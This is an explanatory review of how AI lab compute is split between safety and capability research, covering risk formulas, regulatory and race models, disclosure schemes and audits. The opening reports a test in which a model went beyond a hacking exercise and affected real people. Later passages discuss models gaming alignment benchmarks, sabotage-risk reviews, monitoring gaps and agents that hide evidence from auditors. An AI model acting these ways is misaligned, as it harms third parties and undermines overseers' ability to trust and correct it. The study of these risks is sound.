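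Anthropic's first place is also weak evidence of how its models behave in a particular situation. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on a hacking exercise in which it had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic uses in its public models were off. Without results from other companies' models in the same exercise, the incident doesn't show that the ranking is wrong.

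Better reporting wouldn't solve one problem with tests of models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that outsiders can hardly tell whether training has made a model better aligned or only taught it to do well on alignment benchmarks. If more capable models are better at scoring well without being better aligned, a positive correlation between capability and safety scores could hide a growing gap between measured and actual safety.

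### When safety means a low risk of harm

A model's conduct is only one part of the risk it poses. A simple way to write the risk from a misaligned model is

risk = c × p × m

where c is the damage the model could do, p is the chance that it tries, and m is the chance that safeguards fail to stop it. Safety work mostly lowers p and m, while capability work raises c. Suppose that a new model could do three times as much damage as the last one and is half as likely to try. It would do better on tests of conduct, but with the same safeguards its risk would be 1.5 times as high.

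Misuse works in a similar way. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) estimates a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying the share of dangerous questions it answers by its accuracy on related harmless questions. The safety gap is how much this number rises when someone removes the safeguards. Suppose a small model gets 30% of the harmless questions right, a large one gets 70% right, and both answer 5% of dangerous questions. Without safeguards, both answer every dangerous question, so the small model's number rises from 0.015 to 0.30 and the large model's from 0.035 to 0.70. The large model's gap is more than twice as big, even though both models refused equally often with safeguards in place. The study found that the gap widened with model size in the two families it tested, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download.

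METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much a low estimate of risk can depend on c. The *Risk Report* (2026) first argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It then argues that serious hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent most catastrophes.

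Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

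The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. METR had more access for a second review, which covered the danger that AI will speed up AI research too much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

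If the case that risk is low rests mainly on limited capability, every stronger model weakens it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) recounts Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". The August 2026 rating of "low" indicates more risk, but it covers somewhat different dangers and reflects Anthropic's greater uncertainty, so the difference between the ratings doesn't measure how much risk capability added.

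Safeguards can change the risk without changing the model's capability. Anthropic raised one of its ratings for chemical and biological weapons after discovering that a classifier had had a gap for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report. Fixing such a gap lowers m but leaves the model equally capable.

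## Can safety compute be told apart from capability compute?

A lab that says it has shifted its mix towards safety has to count the two kinds of work separately, and outsiders have to be able to check the count. Anthropic's estimate of 6% is hard to interpret without knowing which jobs the company included. The distinction also matters for policy. In Gan's model, a lab generally loses little by committing to a fixed safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works, but this no longer holds if the safety work also advances capability.

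Chip-hours are easy to count, but some jobs serve both safety and capability. Suppose a lab runs reinforcement learning with one set of tasks for coding and another for honesty, and the run takes 10,000 chip-hours. It would take 9,500 without the honesty tasks and 2,000 without the coding tasks, so honesty added 500 chip-hours and coding added 8,000. Either set of tasks alone would need the remaining 1,500, so any division of them between safety and capability is arbitrary.

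An accountant can put limits on safety's share of compute even when some jobs serve both safety and capability. If 80% of a lab's research compute serves only capability, 5% serves only safety and 15% serves both, safety's share is between 5% and 20%. Publishing all three numbers would be more informative than publishing one, but someone would still have to decide which jobs belong in each group.

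### Intention, effect or subject

The simplest rule counts work as safety research if the people doing it are trying to make AI safer. This rule ignores side effects. RLHF, which came partly from safety researchers, also made language models into better products. A company can also describe almost any project as safety work. The rule's advantage is that people know their purpose when they start a project, whereas its effects may take years to appear. There is also evidence of purpose, such as who proposed the project, what it measured and which team received the results.

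Sorting research by its effects seems closer to what a regulator cares about. Ngo objects that effects are very hard to predict. For example, methods for supervising models on work that people can't easily check may catch misbehaviour, but they will probably also help labs produce good training data. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute kept its theoretical research secret partly because it thought the results might advance capabilities.

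Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard may regard most existing alignment research as useless or harmful. Ngo points out that most machine learning research improves performance in a narrow area and is unlikely to generalise far, so people worried about general AI would count it as neither alignment nor capability research.

A regulator can accept much of this and still sort projects by their effect on capability. A speed limit on capability research works even if some projects are forecast wrongly, as long as the exempt projects together do little to advance capability.

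Ngo prefers to sort research by the kind of problem it studies. One criterion is the distinction between average performance and worst behaviour. The other is whether the aim is to make something work (engineering), explain how models behave (behaviourist science) or explain how they think (cognitivist science). The table gives Ngo's examples.

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
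| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Behaviourist science | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Cognitivist science | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

AI control means safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them, and agent foundations is the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. Ngo defines capability research as work near the top left corner and alignment research as work near the bottom right. The advantage of these definitions is that an outsider can place a project without guessing what it will lead to.

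But the grid gives a spectrum with no dividing line, and Ngo admits that where each field goes is subjective. RLHF and scalable oversight, the most fiercely disputed fields, sit between the two corners. Work near the alignment corner can also have large side effects, as the institute feared its own agent foundations research would. Ngo designed the grid to help people choose what to work on, and it is better suited to that than to settling an audit.

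A government could also regulate only the dangerous part of capability research. IFP, a US think tank, proposes specifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. If a lab crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move resources from those activities into safety research or wider use of existing AI. The government would not have to classify everything a lab does, but it would still have to separate the dangerous activities from the rest, and IFP lists where to draw that boundary as an open question.

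### A definition that errs towards capability

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) make the most careful attempt at a definition so far, though they accept that it will often be wrong. They set three requirements. Restricting the compute that goes to "capabilities activities" should substantially slow AI progress. The restriction should still work when companies adjust or redescribe their work to escape the label. Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capability.

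Counting everything an AI company does as capability would meet all three requirements. Westover and Sheffield reject that option because they want companies to be able to use the rest of their compute for safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. They therefore exempt some work, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If those exemptions prove too hard to judge, they would drop one or both.

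In borderline cases, it is better to wrongly count harmless work as capability work than to miss real capability work. How an activity is classified hardly matters if it uses very little compute.

Preferring the first kind of error makes sense for a cap on capability research, where one large loophole could defeat the policy. But if a safety project counts against the cap, every chip-hour it uses is one that the capability team can't have, so managers have a reason to cancel it. Work that helps both safety and capability would suffer least, because the lab gets some capability in return. Managers would first cancel misclassified safety projects that have no commercial value.

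The same definition would also be a poor measure of how much safety work a lab does, because compute that doesn't qualify for the exemption may still produce a lot of safety. Under the simplest version, which counts all compute as capability, a lab's safety share would be zero by definition, so the lab could never show that it had changed its mix of the two.

Ignoring small jobs is reasonable when the aim is to limit compute, but small jobs can have large effects, as the ten-minute DirectRefusal training did. A small experiment could just as well produce a large gain in capability, and a cap on compute would do little to stop it.

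### From chip-hours to a public disclosure

Dean and Larsen start with a database of everything a company's chips do. For a research job, it records the person responsible, the type of chip, the time, the code and the datasets. It also records any agent that started the job and any other jobs or agents the job started. These links matter when agents launch much of the research, because a job with an innocent description may have started several others. When a model answers questions inside the company, the database records which model it was, the amount of text, usually a transcript, and whether the output is later used in training.

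The company then converts its different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. AI classifiers and people sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work. Dean and Larsen count any compute with "any positive capabilities effects" as capability compute, even if it also improves safety. The main cases are experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models to support any of these.

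Dean and Larsen's own categories soften this rule. They define non-capability research as research with "minimal" side effects on capability, which is a much easier test to pass than having none. If the spillover rate of 0.2 that the AI Futures Project assumes were typical, hardly any safety research would pass the strict test, and it would be unclear whether most of it passed even the softer one. Dean and Larsen admit that a precise definition is hard to give, but they think the exact wording matters little as long as companies can't use the exempt compute in ways that greatly advance capability.

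The table shows their invented example of a company's disclosure, before and after it moves compute away from capability research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capability research | 4% | 11% |
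| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The total for capability, which is the sum of the first two rows, falls from 66% to 20%. Serving customers counts as capability when it feeds back into training, because a company could otherwise produce training data while appearing to serve the public. Of the 46 percentage points freed, 32 go to customers, 7 to classifiers and 7 to non-capability research.

In this example, non-capability work rises from about 6% of all research compute (4 out of 68), close to Anthropic's estimate for its own safety share, to about 37% (11 out of 30). Its compute less than triples, and most of the rise in its share comes from the fall in capability research.

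For actual policy, Dean and Larsen suggest capping capability research at 15% from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", when AI improves itself very quickly, by a year. They don't expect that to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. They published the plan quickly and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

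### Three workloads

In a red-team evaluation, people or AI agents attack a new model to find ways of making it misbehave. The researchers intend this as safety work, and Dean and Larsen would probably treat it as non-capability work if the results went only to the people deciding whether to release the model. But if the lab turned the successful attacks into training tasks for a better hacking agent, the same compute would have generated capability data. The log could show this because it records whether outputs feed into training, but perhaps only months after the company had published its figures.

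Judges might also differ over an evaluation that requires a lot of elicitation. Some would consider building a better scaffold a necessary part of testing what a model can do, while others would call it product development. The answer may hardly matter for Westover and Sheffield, because many tests use only a tiny share of a lab's compute.

A reinforcement learning run that rewards a model for honesty is meant to improve safety, but honesty also makes a coding agent more useful. The run therefore counts as capability work under the rule that any positive effect on capabilities is enough, and the preference for false positives supports the same classification. In Ngo's grid, it falls near RLHF, between the two ends.

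A fair-minded judge could still count a training run as safety work if it rewarded only something narrow, such as admitting to having broken a rule, and left every capability score unchanged. An auditor could check this by reading the code that assigns the rewards and comparing the model before and after the run. Unchanged scores wouldn't prove that the run added no capability, because few benchmarks measure how much time users save when they can trust a model's reports. If honesty is just one of many rewards in the main post-training run, the problem of shared cost returns, and the whole run will almost certainly count as capability.

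An interpretability study of a frontier model is harder to classify by its effects. Suppose researchers train sparse autoencoders on a production model to look for signs of deception. No one can rule out that their findings will help someone design a better architecture, as the work on induction heads did. A rule that excludes work with any positive effect on capabilities might therefore exclude the study if read strictly, while a softer rule that allows minimal effects would probably permit it. Ngo places mechanistic interpretability fairly close to the alignment end, and concept-based interpretability further away.

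The dispute here is about how to treat remote possibilities. A judge who counts only benefits the lab can use in its next model will call the study safety work, but one who thinks a deep understanding of neural networks would transform the field may call it capability work. The better the research is, the more inclined the second judge will be to call it that.

| Workload | By intention | Under Dean and Larsen's rule | In Ngo's grid |
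|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team evaluation | Safety | Non-capability, unless the results help to train a more capable model | Worst case, but concerned with behaviour |
| Reinforcement learning for honesty | Safety | Probably capability | Near RLHF, in the middle |
| Interpretability study | Safety | Non-capability if "minimal" effects are allowed, doubtful if they aren't | Fairly close to the alignment end |

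These choices can change a lab's reported safety share even if its use of compute stays the same. Imagine a lab that uses 1% of its research compute for red-teaming, 3% for honesty training and 2% for interpretability. It would report a safety share of 6% if it counted all work intended to improve safety, 3% if it counted honesty training as capability work, and 1% on the strictest reading, which counts only red-teaming.

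### The incentive to relabel

Today a lab gains little except a better reputation from labeling capability work as safety work. Under a binding 15% cap on capability compute, each chip-hour of capability research that a lab passed off as safety would free another chip-hour for capability research. A required minimum share for safety would create the same incentive.

A company could game the distinction between safety and capability compute without lying. For example, a manager who wanted better coding agents could fund research on automatically checking code for sabotage, which would also teach models to find ordinary bugs. The project's safety purpose might be sincere, but the manager would have chosen it over another safety project because it had more commercial benefits. Dean and Larsen worry about this kind of gaming, deliberate deception by executives, and conspiracies among staff that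 the leadership doesn't know about.

Their disclosures would include descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute each uses. If a fraction f of the non-capability compute is really capability work, and a reader has a chance r of recognising such a project from its description, the chance of catching at least one among n projects is

1 − (1 − f × r)^n

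If a tenth of the compute is mislabelled, a reader who always recognises mislabelling has a 96% chance of finding a case in a sample of 30 projects. A reader who recognises it one time in ten has only a 26% chance. Repeating the exercise every two weeks would help less than expected, because a description that misleads a reader once will probably mislead them again. The sample is therefore good at exposing crude relabelling but much worse at exposing projects that really serve both purposes.

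In the standard economics of enforcement, a penalty deters misconduct if the penalty times the chance of being caught exceeds the gain. At a 26% chance, the penalty would have to be nearly four times the gain. Dean and Larsen want companies to make the disclosures through a channel with penalties for false reports. They would start with the safety frameworks that frontier developers publish under California's SB 53, and later move to financial disclosures or a dedicated law with stronger penalties.

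### What auditors could check

Lifland (2026) writes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors have to check both that the compute they can see follows the claimed split and that the company isn't using other compute they can't see.

Auditors could check the compute they can see by comparing each job's label with its code, data and transcripts, and by tracing any jobs it started. They could also check whether an "evaluation" had produced training data. Finding hidden compute would require an inventory of the lab's chips, and even a complete inventory wouldn't cover work done elsewhere. For example, the AI Futures Project describes an outside firm that uses a lab's model to generate training data and sells the graded results back to the lab. It proposes that labs agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, with interviews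 and whistleblower protections to help enforce the agreement.

Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that with extra measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even then. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a lab capped at 15% for capability might be using 21%. In the simple model of progress with an exponent of 0.45 on compute, and with the same researchers, the lab would then advance about 16% faster than it would at the cap. The error would also exceed the entire 4% that goes to non-capability research in the first disclosure, so such an audit could confirm a large cut in capability research far more easily than a modest increase in safety research.

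Stricter audits can also lead to better concealment. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, study AI agents that can alter the records an auditor relies on. Rare audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent can't learn in advance which cases the auditor will pick. If an agent can erase the evidence, deterrence has to come from making violations less rewarding or concealment harder. Companies differ from software agents, partly because limited wealth caps the penalties they can pay, but auditing them also depends on evidence that survives attempts to hide it. A log of chip-hours is hard to fake if someone else controls it, but a manager's reason for choosing one project over another may never be recorded.

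The AI Futures Project's plan for a minimum share of safety compute is meant to discourage labs from relabelling capability research as safety research. The Project expects regulators to find the two very difficult to distinguish, partly because companies know far more about their own research than regulators do. Auditors would therefore check that the company had published the work. A lab that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with every competitor.

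If a lab had to publish everything from its safety experiments, it might keep its best code and newest methods out of them, which would make the research less relevant to its real models. Publishing everything would also give rivals any capability gains that honest safety researchers happened to make. The group would allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's architecture and let researchers ask auditors for others. It would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capability, and raise it to perhaps 25% if the results were good.

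The group considers another plan competitive with this one. Safety research would stay private, and auditors would check that it was genuine and estimate how much the company would gain by building any capability insights into its frontier models. The government would then adjust the minimum based on those gains. Auditors could classify an honesty run or an interpretability study as safety work and still account for how much it helps capability, but nobody has yet measured that spillover well.

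## How does spillover from safety work change how much safety to buy?

A regulator who sets how much of its compute a lab must give to safety research today has to guess the spillover rate. Gan's model, published in November 2026, is the most direct economic treatment of that choice. In the model, a lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The regulator picks the division that makes a catastrophe least likely without harming customers too much or delaying any capability by more than a year.

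### Compute, knowledge and danger

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can do a lab's coding and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts. Let x, s and i be the shares of compute that go to capability research, safety research and customers:

x + s + i = 1

Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. Its speed is

dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^0.5

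K is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months. φ(F) is research productivity when the lab's best model has capability F. It rises tenfold over the period because stronger models do research faster. Because of the exponent, halving x slows progress by 29% rather than by half.

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S:

dS/dt = σ × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05))

Here σ is what a lab learns in a month if 5% of its compute goes to safety. Half of that learning comes from studying models the lab has already deployed, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half has diminishing returns to compute, so doubling the safety share speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

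The hazard is the chance per month that people lose control of AI for good:

hazard = (h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt) × e^(−S)

h(F) is the danger of spending a month at capability F, and k(F) is the danger of each further step in capability. Knowledge reduces both by the same proportion. If H is the total hazard over the period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

At full speed, capability research gets 50% of compute, safety gets 5% and customers get 45%. The period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Moving compute from customers to safety until safety has 14.8% lowers that chance to 57.7%. Doing most of the safety work early lowers it further, to 51.0%, because what is learned early reduces the risk from everything that comes later.

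These numbers follow from assumed judgments and are not estimates. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which also judged that a strict safety regime would cut it to 40%. Gan treats that regime as a year-long pause and chooses σ to match the drop. The 50/5/45 split is also an assumption. If the initial chance of catastrophe is 25%, the same rise in safety compute lowers it to 16.3%. In both cases the rise removes 38% of the total hazard, but that proportion also depends on σ.

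### Customers or capability research

If the lab takes extra safety compute from customers, every capability arrives on its original date. If it takes the compute from capability research, the frontier advances more slowly. The lab then has longer to learn before it reaches each dangerous level, but it also spends longer exposed to the danger at that level. In the baseline, the extra learning matters more, and a unit of safety compute taken from capability research removes 25% more hazard than one taken from customers.

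Customers can also lose more. Gan measures their loss in services and assumes that the value of services rises with the square root of compute. Cutting customers from 45% to 35.23% of compute therefore reduces the value of their services by 1 − √(35.23/45), or 11.5%, during the period. If the compute comes from capability research instead, customers keep their share but wait longer for better models. They also wait longer for the chips that capability research frees up when the period ends.

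Whether safety work should draw on customers' share or capability research's share therefore depends on how many of those chips customers can use. If they can use all of them, which Gan calls full redeployment, their share jumps to 95% when the period ends. Delay then causes a large loss, so safety work should draw on customers' share. If customers can't use any more than before, it should draw on capability research's share. The two options are equally good at a customer share of 63.5%.

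That threshold isn't robust. If capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, taking a little away causes so little delay that the compute for safety should come from capability research, however much customers could use. Gan calculates from Anthropic's S-1 that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. This suggests that the compute should come from capability research, but the 73% includes safety work, internal use and free users, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

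The case for slowing research also depends on safety research being productive. If it were less than about a sixth as productive as assumed, moving compute to it from capability research would remove less hazard than moving compute to it from customers. If a lab learned nothing from safety compute or any other source, moving compute from capability research to safety would raise the hazard, because the lab would spend longer at each dangerous level of capability.

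### What it costs not to know the spillover

Gan next supposes that the regulator has to fix the shares before anyone knows how safety research works. There are 13 possible "technologies". They differ in how productive safety research is, whether its results still work on stronger models, whether it benefits from growth in total compute, and whether danger continues after the takeoff period. In three of them safety work also advances capability, with a spillover rate of 0.2. The speed of research, relative to its speed at full-speed shares, is then

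√((x + 0.2s) / (0.50 + 0.2 × 0.05))

A rule's regret is how much higher the chance of catastrophe is under that rule than under the best rule for the true technology. The regulator chooses the rule whose largest possible regret is smallest. Under full redeployment, that rule allocates 50% to capability research, 14.5% to safety and 35.5% to customers.

In the ten technologies without spillover, this rule has zero regret to two decimal places. Weak safety research makes a catastrophe far more likely, but it doesn't change how much each rule burdens customers, so the regulator can choose from the same rules in all ten, and the same rule is best.

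With spillover, the worst regret is 5.90 percentage points. Finding out in advance whether spillover exists would reduce it to zero, while finding out whether safety research is weak would leave it unchanged. Spillover matters more because it changes how much safety fits within the regulator's budget. By Gan's equations, a lab that follows the fixed rule finishes about six days early if there is spillover. Customers then get better models and the released chips sooner, which restores services worth about a third of the regulator's budget. A regulator who had expected this could have spent that amount on more safety, raising safety's share to about 19%.

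| Baseline safety technology | Safety share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No spillover | 14.5% | 58.1% |
| Spillover, but the regulator didn't know | 14.5% | 58.7% |
| Spillover, and the regulator knew | About 19% | 53.2% |

In this model, spillover is a reason to do more safety work, which may seem odd to people who distrust safety work that advances capability. Unexpected spillover does a little harm because it leaves the lab less time to learn. When the lab expects spillover, it gives up less by doing safety work, so it does more of it, and the extra safety outweighs the harm from having less time.

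The result depends on what the regulator wants. Gan's regulator does not object to fast progress in itself, and in the baseline the danger ends when the takeoff period does. Someone who wants governments to have time to prepare would count the six days as a loss. Gan also tests only one positive spillover rate, which matches the AI Futures Project's assumption.

Fixed proportions would change the answer much more than a modest spillover does. Suppose a lab could only do capability and safety research in a ratio of ten to one. To raise safety from 5% to 6% of compute, it would have to raise capability research from 50% to 60%, leaving 34% for customers. Capabilities would advance faster, leaving less time to learn, and by the same equations total hazard would fall by less than 1%. If the lab could raise only safety to 6%, taking the compute from customers, hazard would fall by about 6%.

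### Races between labs

Gan's model has one lab and represents that lab's rivals only as a deadline. Models of races between labs predict how much safety each lab would choose for itself. Their results depend heavily on the assumed link between safety and capability.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model an AI race in which safety lowers a team's score. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI, and its chance of causing a disaster is 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

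Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. Gain and loss balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

When μ and the enmity e both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level s of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams makes both choose full safety.

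In this model, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams know each other's capabilities. By contrast, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which extends Gan's work to competing labs, describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

A positive spillover would weaken the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe. If a unit of safety lowered a team's score by only 1 − t, cutting corners would gain less, and the balance would become

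s = μ / ((1 − t) × e × n)

With t at 0.2, the two teams choose s = 0.625, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 37.5%. Once t reaches 0.5, they choose full safety. Under fixed proportions, a team could not gain capability by reducing safety. The most capable team would also be the safest, and adding teams would tend to improve the winner's safety.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each lab buy compute and divide it between performance (Xp) and safety (Xs):

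performance = B × Xp^β

safety = A × Xs^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster. If θ is positive, stronger systems are harder to make safe, and if it is negative, performance helps safety. A negative θ might occur where customers only value safe systems, as with self-driving cars. The model assumes that safety compute never raises performance, so it has no spillover from safety work to capability.

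When the labs are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is below α/β and more likely if θ is above it. This is because doubling both kinds of compute multiplies safety by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5, safety rises by 41% if θ is 0 and falls by 29% if θ is 2. Jensen and colleagues checked the effect of cheaper compute numerically for many parameter values but didn't prove it.

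They also found that subsidising a lab that is only somewhat more cautious than its rival often makes a disaster more likely. The rival cuts corners on safety to keep up, and the cautious lab can't make up for it. A very large subsidy does reduce the risk, because the rival can no longer compete.

If the proportions of safety and performance compute were fixed, competition couldn't push a lab to move compute from safety to performance, and only the effect of scale would remain. If safety compute also raised performance, labs would buy more of it to help them win. When θ is positive, the added performance would make safety slightly harder to achieve. With 6 units of safety compute, 94 units of performance compute, a spillover of 0.2 and θ = 1, this effect cancels only about 1% of the gain from a little more safety compute.

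In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide a fixed stock of resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Past a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect the result to be bad for them. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* gives Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

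In this model, giving every firm more resources always speeds up the race. If the industry is below the critical size, it also makes the outcome safer, because firms put enough of the extra resources into safety. Above that size, it makes the outcome more dangerous. Limits on compute could therefore make the outcome more dangerous in an industry with few firms.

With fixed proportions, dividing the industry among more firms couldn't shift its resources towards speed, so the main argument against competition would disappear. Spillover would also weaken the model's result that a firm can slow its rivals by credibly committing to more safety. Rivals slow down because the committed firm is less of a threat, and they have less reason to slow down if its safety work also makes it faster.

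These models assume that labs calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people in an experimental race were more likely to choose unsafe over safe development when they were behind. A trailing lab would find a safety requirement with high spillover easier to accept because the lab would lose less ground by complying.

### When cheaper safety speeds up development

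Safety work can speed up AI development even when it teaches nothing about capability. People often take more risks when their equipment is safer, such as driving faster in a safer car. Economists call this risk compensation. Anthropic's pause on general releases is a mild example, since progress on misuse filters will bring the next release forward.

A small invented example shows how strong the effect can be. A lab chooses a level of capability C, and the chance of disaster is C/S, where S is the amount of safety work. If there is no disaster, the lab values the outcome at C + 20, where 20 is the value of life without AI. The lab maximises

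(1 − C/S) × (C + 20)

by choosing C = (S − 20)/2. When S is 100, it chooses 40 and the chance of disaster is 40%. When S doubles to 200, it chooses 90 and the chance rises to 45%. But if the lab can't build anything above 50, doubling the safety work cuts the chance from 40% to 25%, since the lab has little room to take more risk.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes Robert Trager and colleagues' model of competing firms. In the model, competition strengthens risk compensation and can wipe out the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. But once firms have pushed performance as far as is practical, any further improvement in safety reduces risk. Small safety improvements therefore reduce risk most reliably when firms are reckless, because reckless firms are already near that limit.

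Modeling Cooperation thinks it highly unlikely that better safety methods would make the world more dangerous. In the model, this happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance, as in the invented example, and a particular formula determines who wins. But the model leaves out spillover. If safety research also helped firms build stronger systems, the limit on performance would move, and some risk compensation would return.

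*When is AI safety research harmful* argues that some powerful systems may stay off the market because they fail too often to make money, or because their makers fear for their own lives. Safety work that removes the frequent failures but leaves the rare, catastrophic ones could make such a system profitable while it is still dangerous. A regulator can limit this risk by directly controlling how fast capabilities advance. In Gan's model, the regulator sets all three shares, so the lab cannot respond to cheaper safety by speeding up.

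### A third, a quarter or some other share

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, which is far above current practice. Gan notes that the White House Accord of September 2026 sets no share of compute for safety.

The table applies Gan's equations and baseline judgments to a lab that devotes a third of its research compute to safety. The target doesn't specify who pays for this, so the table covers both possibilities. Each pair of results shows the outcome first without spillover, then with a spillover rate of 0.2.

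| Who pays | Capability, safety and customer shares | Month when the takeoff period ends | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (full speed) | 50%, 5%, 45% | 18.0 / 18.0 | 75% / 75% |
| Customers | 50%, 25%, 25% | 18.0 / 17.6 | 46% / 47% |
| Capability research | 36.7%, 18.3%, 45% | 19.8 / 19.3 | 47% / 49% |

On these assumptions, a spillover of 0.2 hardly weakens the case for devoting a third of resources to safety. It adds one or two percentage points to the risk, while meeting the target reduces the risk by more than 25 points. The pace of AI again depends more on where the resources come from. With spillover, the takeoff period ends almost two weeks early if they are taken from serving customers and more than a month late if they are taken from capability research.

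Customers would also lose about a quarter of their services during the period if the whole increase came out of their share, more than twice the loss Gan's regulator allows. The AI Futures Project deals with this by pairing its minimum for safety with a minimum for outside customers, so capability research has to supply the rest. A 100% minimum for customers would stop capability research. Lifland argues that nearly all such rules need audited reports of compute use, even those that don't mention compute, because a lab could use hidden chips to break them.

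Other arguments for particular shares rest on analogies. ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, proposes that labs commit 25% of their compute to safety once their models reach 205 on Epoch AI's capability index, where GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% comes from nuclear power, where the low end for safety is often 20–30% of a plant's capital cost. ptd accepts that this is too little, since AI that outperforms top experts might arrive at about 210, but defends the figure as a politically realistic precedent. However, the share of a reactor's cost that goes to safety is not evidence of how much another chip-hour of safety research would reduce the risk from AI, or how much it would speed up AI progress.

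In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from what safety is worth. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

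This calculation supports spending a great deal on safety if the spending works. The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, so research that removed a tenth of it would justify only a tenth as much. Spillover lowers the net cost of safety work, because the capability it produces is worth something to customers, but it also brings dangerous models sooner. Gan's results suggest that at a spillover rate of 0.2, the saving can pay for enough extra safety to outweigh the lost time. If the rate were much higher, or if safety research taught us less than Gan assumes, the lost time could outweigh the extra safety.
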